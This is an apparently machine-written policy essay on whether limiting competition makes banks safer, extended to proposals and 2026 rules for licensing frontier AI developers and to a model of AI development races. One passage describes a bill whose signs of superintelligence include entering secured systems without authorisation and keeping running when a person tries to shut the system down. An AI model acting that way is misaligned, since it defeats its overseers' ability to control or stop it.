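In Keeley's argument, the bank decides how much risk to take. Boyd and De Nicolo pointed out in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that borrowers also choose. A bank with few competitors charges more for loans, which leaves a business borrower with less of the profit from a safe project. The borrower may then prefer a project that pays a little more but sometimes fails.

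Suppose a firm borrows £100 and can choose between two projects. The safe one returns £130 for certain. The risky one returns £131 with a probability of 95 per cent and nothing otherwise, in which case the firm cannot repay. At an interest rate of 6 per cent, the firm keeps £24 from the safe project and an average of £23.75 from the risky one (£25 if it succeeds), so it chooses the safe one. At 20 per cent, it keeps £10 from the safe project and an average of £10.45 from the risky one, so it chooses the risky one.

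The bank still prefers the higher rate because it receives £114 on average, compared with £106 from the safe loan. The firm would stay with the safe project at rates up to 11 per cent, but even that rate would bring the bank only £111. In this example, an open market keeps the loan rate low and borrowers careful, but a protected bank makes more money from borrowers who sometimes default.

If Boyd and De Nicolo are right, high loan rates endanger a bank even though they produce the profit that is supposed to keep it cautious. Their model assumes that risky projects succeed or fail together, as property projects in one city might, so the bank either collects from every borrower or fails. When defaults are spread out, however, a bank can cover a few of them with the interest that other borrowers pay.

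### When both effects operate

In *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010), Martinez-Miera and Repullo changed Boyd and De Nicolo's model so that only some borrowers default at once. Borrowers still take more risk when interest rates are high. More competition lowers loan rates, which reduces defaults but also reduces the interest the bank earns from borrowers who repay, leaving it less income to cover losses from the defaults that still occur.

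A hypothetical bank has no capital and owes depositors £102 at the end of the year for every £100 it lent at the start. It recovers nothing from borrowers who default, and defaults triple in a bad year.

| Competition | Loan rate | Defaults in an ordinary year | Defaults in a bad year | Most defaults the bank can survive | Bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 16% | 6% | 18% | 12.1% | Fails |
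| Moderate | 8% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 5.6% | Survives |
| Intense | 4% | 1% | 3% | 1.9% | Fails |

In Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, adding banks to a market at first lowers the probability of bank failure and later raises it, so the relation is U-shaped. A protected bank earns the largest profits to absorb loan losses, but it can still fail because the high rates it charges make its borrowers riskier. More competition lowers those rates and makes borrowers safer, but eventually leaves banks with almost no profits to absorb losses.

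A regulator would find this result hard to use without knowing which side of the U its industry is on. Closing entry could make a market with three banks more fragile but one with three hundred safer. The model also treats all banks as identical, so it leaves out whether newcomers are better or worse run than incumbents, which mattered a great deal in the 1920s.

### What happened when states lifted their limits on branches

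From the 1970s, most American states removed their restrictions on bank branches at different dates, which let economists test the effects of removing them. Small banks had fought hard for the restrictions. In 1939 a spokesman for independent bankers told Congress that branch banking was "monopolistic, undemocratic and with tinges of fascism", according to a Cato Institute article on the removal of the restrictions.

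Jayaratne and Strahan compared states before and after they allowed banks to branch statewide, and controlled for national trends using states that had not yet changed their laws. In *The Finance-Growth Nexus* (1996), they found that a state's yearly growth in income per person rose by 0.51 to 1.19 percentage points after the reform. Banks did not lend much more, but their loans turned out better. In a 1998 study, they found that loan losses and operating costs fell, mainly because well-run banks took business from badly run ones. Borrowers received most of the savings through lower loan rates.

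This pattern matches Carlson and Mitchener's findings for the 1920s. The growth estimate is large, however, and Donald Freeman argued in 2002 that states tended to lift the restrictions when their economies were doing unusually badly. If so, some of the later growth was ordinary recovery. The same objection applies to loan losses, since fewer borrowers default in a recovery, but it does not explain why better banks gained ground on worse ones.

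The newcomers were mostly established banks from elsewhere in the same state, so these reforms provide little evidence about what happens when a government makes it easier to found a new bank. Regulation (2019) reports that the number of American commercial banks fell continuously from its peak of 14,496 in 1984. The number of bank offices rose from 57,227 that year to 90,117 in 2008, so many towns may have gained competing banks even as the national total fell.

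### Concentration and entry restrictions in 69 countries

In *Bank concentration, competition, and crises* (2006), Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine used data from 69 countries, which had 47 banking crises between them from 1980 to 1997. They measured concentration by the three largest banks' share of all bank assets. Crises were less likely where that share was higher, even after they adjusted for growth, inflation, regulation and other differences between countries.

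Beck and his colleagues also looked at restrictions on competition, including the share of applications for new bank licences that the authorities refused. Countries with tighter restrictions were more likely to have a crisis, which is evidence against closing the industry, although the result for concentration alone would support it. Closing entry is one way to produce concentration, but the two had opposite associations with stability.

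The results on concentration and on refused applications are compatible if banking systems become concentrated for different reasons. In some, such as Canada's in the 1930s, large, diversified banks have won customers in an open market. Others have few banks because officials refuse applicants, which may protect weak banks and leave the regulator close to their owners, as in Italy before 1893. The result on refusals is more relevant to a government deciding whether to stop issuing licences.

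It is also the weaker of the two. The information on entry rules came from a survey in the late 1990s, after most of the crises had happened. Some governments may have started refusing more applicants because their banks had collapsed. With 47 crises in very different countries, a few cases can also strongly influence the estimates.

### Hundreds of estimates and little agreement

For their meta-analysis *Bank Competition and Financial Stability: Much Ado About Nothing?* (2016), Zigraiova and Havranek gathered 598 estimates of the relation between bank competition and stability from 31 studies. They put the estimates on a common scale and examined which features of the studies explained the differences. The average relation was close to zero. They also found moderate publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish some results more readily than others, and the average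 relation stayed small after they corrected for it.

The results varied with how researchers measured competition and stability. Studies that treat concentration as a lack of competition can easily reach different results from studies that use the gap between a bank's prices and its costs, since a concentrated market may still be competitive. An average near zero may therefore hide real effects that run in opposite directions in different markets, much as the U-shaped theory predicts. The meta-analysis at least makes it hard to claim that research has shown that protection from competition reliably makes banks safer.

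Newer, more carefully designed studies still disagree. In *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (2017), Jiang, Levine and Lin studied the gradual opening of American states to banks from other states, reasoning that banks closer to the new entrants would face more competition. They found that more competition reduced profits and charter values and made banks riskier, as Keeley had argued. Goetz, in *Competition and bank stability* (2018), also studied the removal of barriers between American banking markets, but found that easier entry made banks more stable and improved the quality of their assets.

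Both studies cover banks with insured deposits, but nineteenth-century national banks had no deposit insurance and still failed less often where entry was expensive. Charter value therefore seems to restrain some banks. How much this matters compared with the benefits of removing weak banks appears to depend on who the new competitors are and how protected the market was before they entered.

### New bank charters since 2008

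Almost no new banks opened in the United States in the years after the financial crisis, although no law closed the industry. Adams and Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, report that more than 130 new banks opened a year on average from 1976 to 2009. Only four opened in total from 2010 to 2015.

Adams and Gramlich estimated that about three-quarters of the fall in new banks after the crisis would have happened without any change in regulation, because interest rates were very low and the economy was weak. A new bank makes most of its early income from the difference between what it charges on loans and what it pays on deposits, and near-zero interest rates narrowed that difference. The remaining quarter still amounts to more than 30 fewer new banks a year. Critics of regulation blamed the rules that followed the crisis. In 2009 the FDIC extended the period of special supervision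 for new banks from three years to seven, and it expected them to hold extra capital throughout. It returned to three years in 2016.

Regulators did have reason to be wary of new banks. Lee and Yom, two FDIC economists, found in 2016 that about 13 per cent of the 1,042 banks founded between 2000 and 2008 had failed, compared with about 5 per cent of small established banks. The new banks had grown quickly and lent heavily for property development. This supports the claim that new banks are themselves riskier, at least when they open during a boom, but it does not show whether they made established banks riskier too.

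Openings recovered only slightly, to between a handful and about fifteen in most later years. By 2025 the country had about 4,400 insured banks and savings institutions, and the federal authorities had become more welcoming to new ones. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, said in December 2025 that his office had received 14 applications for new charters that year, almost as many as in the previous four years together. In October the office had conditionally approved Erebor Bank, which planned to serve technology companies, and in December it conditionally approved five national trust banks for digital-asset firms. Some of the five already had state licences, and trust banks generally do not take insured deposits or make ordinary loans, so these approvals add less competition for local banks than five ordinary new banks would. In January 2026 the FDIC approved deposit insurance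 for banks owned by Ford and General Motors.

The statutory conditions had hardly changed between the four openings of 2010 to 2015 and these approvals, but interest rates were higher and officials were using their discretion differently. Judging whether a licence is open therefore requires looking at how many applicants are approved and how long they wait, as well as at the published rules.

### Banks too big to fail

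Charter value restrains a bank's owners only if they lose the charter when the bank fails. Governments often rescue very large banks because they fear that a collapse would spread. In the earlier example, the bank earning 10 a period refused a gamble with an expected gain of 4.5. If its owners think the government would save the bank and leave them in control in six failures out of ten, their expected loss falls from 10 to 4, and they accept the gamble.

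A government can instead protect a bank's creditors and let its shareholders lose everything. The owners then still risk their charter, but lenders have less reason to charge a risky bank more. Suppose a bank earns 10 without gambling, and a gamble with a 90% chance of success would bring in 12 if it succeeded. If worried lenders demand an extra 7 in interest, the owners would keep only 5 from a successful gamble, so the bank refuses. If lenders expect a rescue and demand nothing extra, the owners' expected earnings from the gamble are 0.9 × 12, or 10.8, so the bank accepts.

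The American authorities took this second course with Continental Illinois, one of the country's largest banks, in 1984. They protected all its depositors and creditors, while the shareholders lost nearly everything. The Comptroller of the Currency then told Congress that the eleven largest banks would get similar protection. O'Hara and Shaw found in 1990 that these banks' shares rose by about 1.3 per cent more than usual on the news. Investors evidently expected the promise to benefit shareholders, probably by making borrowing cheaper. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the authorities again protected all depositors, including the uninsured, but not shareholders.

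Closing banking to new entrants can give bank owners both more reason to avoid risk and more reason to expect a rescue. A bank with few competitors earns more, which makes its charter more valuable and gives its owners more to lose if it fails. But when no new banks can enter, mergers and failures leave the remaining banks larger, and a finance minister will find it harder to let one of three national banks collapse than one of three hundred local ones. Higher profits can make the owners of a small protected bank cautious but may do little to restrain the owners of a bank too important for the state to let fail. Regulators have tried to deal with this by requiring more capital from the largest banks and by planning how to close them at their investors' expense. Such plans would restore the threat of losing the charter if investors believed that a government would carry them out.

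## Proposals and rules for licensing AI developers, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee and asked Congress to require a licence for the most capable AI models. At the time, anyone in the United States could train and sell an AI model without one. Congress had not created such a licence by December 2026. By then, however, the government had forced Anthropic, a rival developer, to withdraw two models from public use, and OpenAI had held back a third model at officials' request.

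### The first proposals

Altman suggested a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away from a company that broke safety standards. He also told the senators that new rules should not slow small companies, researchers or open-source projects. Wheeler notes in his Brookings commentary that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar proposal soon afterwards.

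Two more detailed proposals followed that year. In July, Markus Anderljung and co-authors, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper proposed safety standards for frontier models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that might endanger public safety. It also proposed a duty to register and report, and several ways to enforce the standards, including a licence to release such a model and perhaps one to develop it. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for an independent licensing body. The body would have licensed developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and of models for risky uses such as facial recognition.

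None of these proposals fixed the number of licences. Any company that met the conditions could have got one, but most of the conditions were left for later, so it is impossible to know how many companies would have qualified.

Later bills put more weight on testing. A U.S. Senate bill in the Congress that ended in January 2025 would have set up an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models. Hawley and Blumenthal returned in 2025 with a bill that would require developers above a computing threshold to let the Department of Energy test their models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A company that may not sell a product until a government department has tested it still depends on permission, even if the law does not call it a license.

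### Could a government enforce a licence?

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a response to the 2023 proposals, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a malicious developer can ignore a licence requirement, so the government would have to monitor the data centres where companies train models. It would have to monitor more and more of them as training gets cheaper.

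They estimated that training Falcon, then one of the most capable models that anyone could download, would cost less than $1 million. Falcon needed 384 graphics processors for 60 days, or about 553,000 processor-hours. At the rental prices they quoted, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate is right only with a cheap supplier or a bulk discount. They also noted that training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. At that pace, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years. A licence would therefore delay the spread of any given capability by a few years at most.

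This argument is good for older capabilities but weaker for the frontier. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and the number of American firms building them at five to ten. A regulator can find ten companies that spend that much, but it will struggle to control everyone who can later reproduce their older work cheaply.

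Wheeler expected "pirate AI" because capable models were already free to download. At the FCC he dealt with unlicensed radio stations, one of which was a laptop connected to a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. His staff could find these stations with direction-finding equipment because broadcasting reveals a station's position, but running a downloaded model at home reveals much less.

### Would a licence protect the leading companies?

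Narayanan and Kapoor also expected licensing to leave only a few companies able to build the best models. Thousands of apps built on these models would then share the same security flaws. Employers who screened applicants with the same model might all reject the same person. The licensed companies would also gain influence over public opinion and AI policy, where they could dismiss critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology.

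Supporters reply that licensing rules can exempt small companies. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate only the most capable models, and the sponsors of the main 2026 bill made the same point. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin said the bill covered only the "handful of companies" with the most powerful models and not startups.

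A high threshold protects small companies only while they stay small. A newcomer has to cross it to challenge the leaders, so it needs a licence just as it becomes a serious rival. If officials rarely granted these licences, the result would resemble England's six-partner rule, which let in only small rivals. The effect of a threshold therefore depends on how hard the licence is to get.

Wheeler thought Altman had "two-thirds of the right idea". He wanted the safety standards and the new agency, but not licences for a chosen few. His model was the FCC's approval of electrical devices. Any manufacturer can sell a talking toy that gives off radio signals if the toy meets the FCC's limits on interference. In economic terms this is still a licence, though an open one, because an uncertified toy may not be sold. But the FCC does not have to choose between toymakers, and its standard limits the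 product's effects on others, so a new manufacturer with an unusual design can pass as easily as an established one.

### Setting the threshold by company

Proposals of this kind usually apply to developers who train a model using more than a set amount of computing. California's SB 1047 set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and an amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

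Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute is already failing as a regulatory threshold. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released its o1 models, which improve their answers by using more computing power when responding to a question. The small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Training compute is also hard to measure. A law would have to specify whether to count a failed run that the company restarted, or the computing that produced artificial training data.

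One proposal would regulate AI companies according to what they spend. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending changes less quickly than model design, and lawmakers understand it better. A high enough spending threshold also spares startups, which reduces the pressure towards concentration.

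A company might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that American law already treats related companies as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy cases, and that such a division would be easy to spot among so few firms. They concede that rules for the biggest spenders would not be enough if cheap models become dangerous too.

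The paper Ball co-wrote takes no position on licences. A company above the paper's threshold might only have to disclose its safety tests, or it might need an operating licence and constant inspection, as a nuclear power station does. The proposal identifies which companies should have duties, and a legislature could combine it with either an open or a closed licence. Ball later joined the White House's science and technology office.

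### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The administration then drafted an order to give the government early access to such models. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that Google, Microsoft and other companies had agreed in May to provide access.

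According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry wanted 14. President Trump rejected that draft and on 2 June signed an order with a limit of 30 days.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems. Under a voluntary framework, a developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together.

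According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. Section 3(c) rules out such an approach by providing that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), took the clause as confirmation that the administration preferred voluntary cooperation.

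### Export controls and the release of GPT-5.6

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, reports that the controls forced Anthropic to remove both models from public access. This is the fullest account of what followed, though the think tank opposes the administration on most issues.

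On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for the limited release, which Altman called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release. The wait was twelve days, much shorter than the 30 days in the order, but no published rule had set its length or the conditions for ending it.

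The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it, so a company that wants to enter the market cannot look up what it would have to show or how long officials may take.

### Is this licensing in fact?

The Center for American Progress argues that the government now decides which standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may use it. The government's steps together work like a licence, although no single step creates one. On this view, OpenAI agreed to the June request because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

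The administration made participation voluntary in its order and promised in the opening section not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". In September, Vice President JD Vance said that the administration wanted to regulate smartly and that he was uneasy to see frontier companies asking for rules.

The Anthropic case supports the think tank's claim more strongly than the OpenAI case does. The government applied export controls to Anthropic's two models, and these controls ordinarily make it unlawful to supply a listed item abroad without the Commerce Department's permission. That is a real licensing power, although Congress did not design it for deciding which AI models Americans may use. OpenAI received only a request, and it may have complied out of fear, because its managers shared the concern about computer attacks, or because it valued good relations with the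 government more than twelve days of sales. The claim would be easier to judge if some company had refused such a request and released its model anyway.

Even so, a newcomer would be unwise to ignore a request from officials who had recently removed a competitor's product from the market. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the officials' discretion. Officials could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested, or give early access to political allies. The think tank also notes that the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February over a separate matter. There is no evidence here that officials have shown such favouritism, but secret criteria would make it hard to detect, much as secrecy hid the state of Banca Romana.

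The think tank wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and court review. One of the bills already before Congress contains much of this.

### Four bills compared

| Bill | Threshold | Gatekeeper | Deadline | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Outside assessment for developers with over $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years | A licensed private auditor; the Secretary of Commerce in an emergency | Audit reports at least every six months; emergency orders last up to 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time | The auditor cannot block a release, but the Secretary can suspend a model |
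| American AI Security Act | "Covered foundation models", before release or after a substantial change | The NSA | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | The developer must generally follow the NSA's recommendations before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year | The Department of Homeland Security | No review before release; incident reports within 15 days | The department can order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |
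| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and advanced AI development more widely | A future federal agency | A pause until the agency exists | No release of superintelligence |

### The FRONTIER Act and its auditors

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would create three tiers of developer. The lowest tier would include anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours, but they would not need anyone's approval.

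To count as "large," a developer must also have had more than $50 million of revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. A large developer must publish a safety plan, pay for a yearly audit, and file a statement naming its main owners, along with a fee. It may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file, and the penalty for doing so is $10,000 a day. Legally this is a permission, but the bill gives officials no power to reject a truthful and complete statement.

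"Very large" developers must also hire an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor judges whether the company's precautions are good enough and recommends corrections, and the company has 14 days to say what it will do about them. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. Catastrophes include any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. An auditor who finds that such a catastrophe is imminent must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

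The Secretary could suspend the model with or without a referral. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. It could go to court once a final order replaced the first, provisional one, or earlier on constitutional grounds. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day and lead to prison. No other official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. If the bill had been law in June, it might have prevented the export controls on Anthropic's models, depending on the reasons the Commerce Department gave for them.

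These duties grow with a company's size, so unlike grandfathering, they burden incumbents more than challengers. A challenger that has spent $900 million has only the lightest duties, while the incumbents must pay for auditors. Because of the revenue tests, a company that had spent $20 billion and sold almost nothing would also be in the lowest tier, although its models might be as dangerous as any. Incumbents do get a small advantage in timing, since companies that are already "large" when the bill becomes law have a year to comply, whereas later ones may have only 90 days from the date they qualify.

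Any shortage is more likely to be of auditors. To get a licence, an auditor must prove its independence from the AI industry and show that every part of its assessment plan is adequate. It can lose the licence if a model it approved turns out to be unsafe. The bill does not limit the number of auditors, but few organisations may qualify. Suppose two do, and both are fully booked when a growing developer passes the $5 billion threshold. The developer has 90 days to hire one of them and then risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Its established rivals, which hired their auditors earlier, would not face this problem.

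Obernolte and Trahan seem to have anticipated a possible shortage of auditors. Their bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on the number of licensed auditors, their capacity and any barriers to entry. These reports would reveal a shortage but not fix it. The sponsors also reduced demand for auditors before introducing the bill. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June draft that required all large developers to hire licensed auditors. The bill now requires this only of very large developers.

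Supporters of private auditors, such as the Foundation for American Innovation in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, argue that specialists have more expertise and capacity than a government department, and that competition among them will keep their methods current. Competition could also lead them to please the companies that pay them. The bill tries to prevent this by allowing auditors' licences to be revoked for bad work, but it also protects auditors from almost all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe.

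### Review by the National Security Agency

Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced the American AI Security Act with Mike Lawler on 10 November, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The bill would require developers to let the NSA examine a model, and information about its training and safety tests, before its first release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would look for abilities that could help someone carry out serious computer attacks or build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer thinks outside auditors cannot replace the government because they lack its capacity and security clearances.

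This is the closest of the four bills to an ordinary licence, because a developer must normally satisfy an official reviewer before releasing a model. Its most useful protection for newcomers is the deadline. If the government does not finish its review in time, the developer may release the model, so an agency could not keep companies out simply by ignoring their applications.

Even a short delay can cost a newcomer more than an incumbent. Suppose a new company spends $10 million a month on staff and rented computers and has nothing else to sell. A 60-day review would cost it about $20 million before its first sale. An established company may spend far more in that time, but it can keep selling its previous model. The cost makes entry harder but doesn't prohibit it, and it is modest for a company that has already spent hundreds of millions on training.

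### The shutdown bill and the superintelligence bill

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. No one would need permission to launch a system. Since the bill applies only to systems that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, a new company's first product would be exempt until it had earned that much in a year. The threshold also exempts models that a company uses only internally, even though those could also get out of control.

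The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill's signs of superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down.

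The ban on superintelligence would treat all companies alike, but the pause might favor incumbents. If they could keep selling their existing models while nobody could develop new ones of similar strength, the companies at the frontier when the pause began would face no new competitors at that level until it ended. This would be a side effect of the bill, whose sponsors are not allies of the large developers, and it would depend on how the law defined "advanced".

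### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of the four bills had become law by the start of December. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might reach a vote in December.

Obernolte's partnership with Trahan was under strain by then. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him. The original would stop states from adding their own duties for developers in the areas it covers, whereas her version would override only weaker state laws. Her version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not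 agreed to the changes.

The American AI Security Act was before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, and the AI Kill Switch Act was before the Homeland Security Committee. Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, wanted a vote before the session ended. Democrats won both chambers in November, and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. President Trump can still veto bills the new majorities pass.

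### What the companies wanted

In 2023, when there was no licence for AI developers, OpenAI and Microsoft called for one. By 2026, the large developers were more enthusiastic about audits. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure, transparency and outside auditing. In September, OpenAI called for federal rules aimed at the few best-funded laboratories and said these rules should reduce the concentration of power.

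One explanation is that incumbents want licensing only if they expect to get a licence easily. After June 2026, no developer could be sure of that. Audits by private firms are a more predictable requirement, and a national law would spare the companies from following different rules in each state. The companies may also believe what they say about the dangers. Their support is a reason to look closely at who bears the burden of each bill, but the FRONTIER Act places its heaviest duties on the largest developers, so protecting them is unlikely to be its only purpose.

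### China's register

China has required permission for many public AI services since August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules also require AI output to uphold "core socialist values", which gives officials wide discretion. A company that develops a model only for research or for its own use does not need to register it.

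The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, an increase of about 15 a month. It had set no maximum. These numbers count services, not companies, and one company can register several. They also leave out applicants who gave up or were still waiting, so they don't measure how easy it is to register. Still, they are evidence that a government can make permission compulsory, and even use it for political control, while admitting hundreds of services.

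### No measure caps the number of developers

None of these proposals or rules limits how many companies may develop frontier AI. Any that restrict entry do so through costly conditions, or through officials' discretion and the delay it brings.

| Measure | Cap on developers | Costly condition | Discretion and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing proposals of 2023 | No | Safety standards, mostly left for later | An agency could refuse or withdraw the licence |
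| Order of 2 June 2026 | No | None; participation is voluntary | Up to 30 days of government access |
| Export controls and the GPT-5.6 request | No | None published | The main restriction |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Reports and audits that increase with size | Emergency orders; a possible wait for an auditor |
| American AI Security Act | No | Changes that the NSA recommends | Up to 60 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | A working means of shutdown | Orders after an incident |
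| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No | None before the agency exists | A pause of unknown length |
| China's register | No | A security assessment | Wide discretion over approval |

Two of these measures could still have some of the effects of a closed licence. The pause in the superintelligence bill would do so if it froze development while existing models stayed on sale, and the unpublished American framework would do so if officials approved the companies they already knew and kept others waiting. Outsiders could see the bill's closure in its text. To detect closure under the framework, they would need to know how many companies asked for approval and how long each waited, and the government publishes neither figure.

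## What closing the list of frontier AI developers would do

No country has fixed the number of companies that may develop frontier AI, so any estimate of the effects has to come from other licensed trades, economic models of technology races, or how the leading developers behave without a licence.

### The market in late 2026

The leading developers are already very large. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. In September, Axios put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion, also citing unnamed sources. Reaching the frontier requires spending on a similar scale. Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier* reports that Meta spent more than a year and tens of billions of dollars rebuilding its AI work, and that it expected to spend up to $145 billion in 2026.

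Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full in October, fourteen months after it began what its *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) calls an overhaul. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

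So a rich company can still catch up in little more than a year. Meta's example is much weaker evidence about start-ups, since Meta had been releasing language models for years and had a large advertising business to pay for the work. Whether a closed list would have stopped Meta depends on when the list closed and how officials treated a company that had fallen behind. A list closed in May 2023, when Altman testified, would have shut out xAI, which launched that July.

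How concentrated the market looks depends on what one counts. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, gives a concentration index of about 490 for the organisations that produced frontier models in 2025, roughly the index for twenty equal developers. But counting models gives a model that nobody buys the same weight as one that earns billions. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) names only three major companies selling model access to large businesses in April 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Three equal firms would have an index of about 3,333.

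The economic research institute INET (2024) counted at least 14 companies with frontier models in October 2024. In *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) found fierce competition among the leaders, but also economies of scale and scope that could reduce their number over time. If they are right, the number of developers may shrink even with open entry, as the number of Scottish banks did.

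Open-weight models are the main alternative to the leaders' products. Chinese ones drew about 66 per cent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, and American developers drew 33 per cent. These figures cover one platform and measure use rather than spending. If the Chinese models cost a tenth as much per request, they would account for only about 17 per cent of what customers paid. The open models are also weaker. SiliconANGLE reported in September that Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points on the Artificial Analysis index for its best open-weight model, about 12 behind Claude Opus 5.5, though a gap in points is hard to convert into months of lag.

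### How the number of developers changes the risk they take

The safety case for a short list of developers is that rivals in a race cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

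A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

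The risk therefore rises with the number of teams and with their enmity. It falls as µ grows, because a team with a large lead in ability gains little by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. These formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| Setting | Teams | They know nobody's capability | They know only their own | They know everyone's |
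|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
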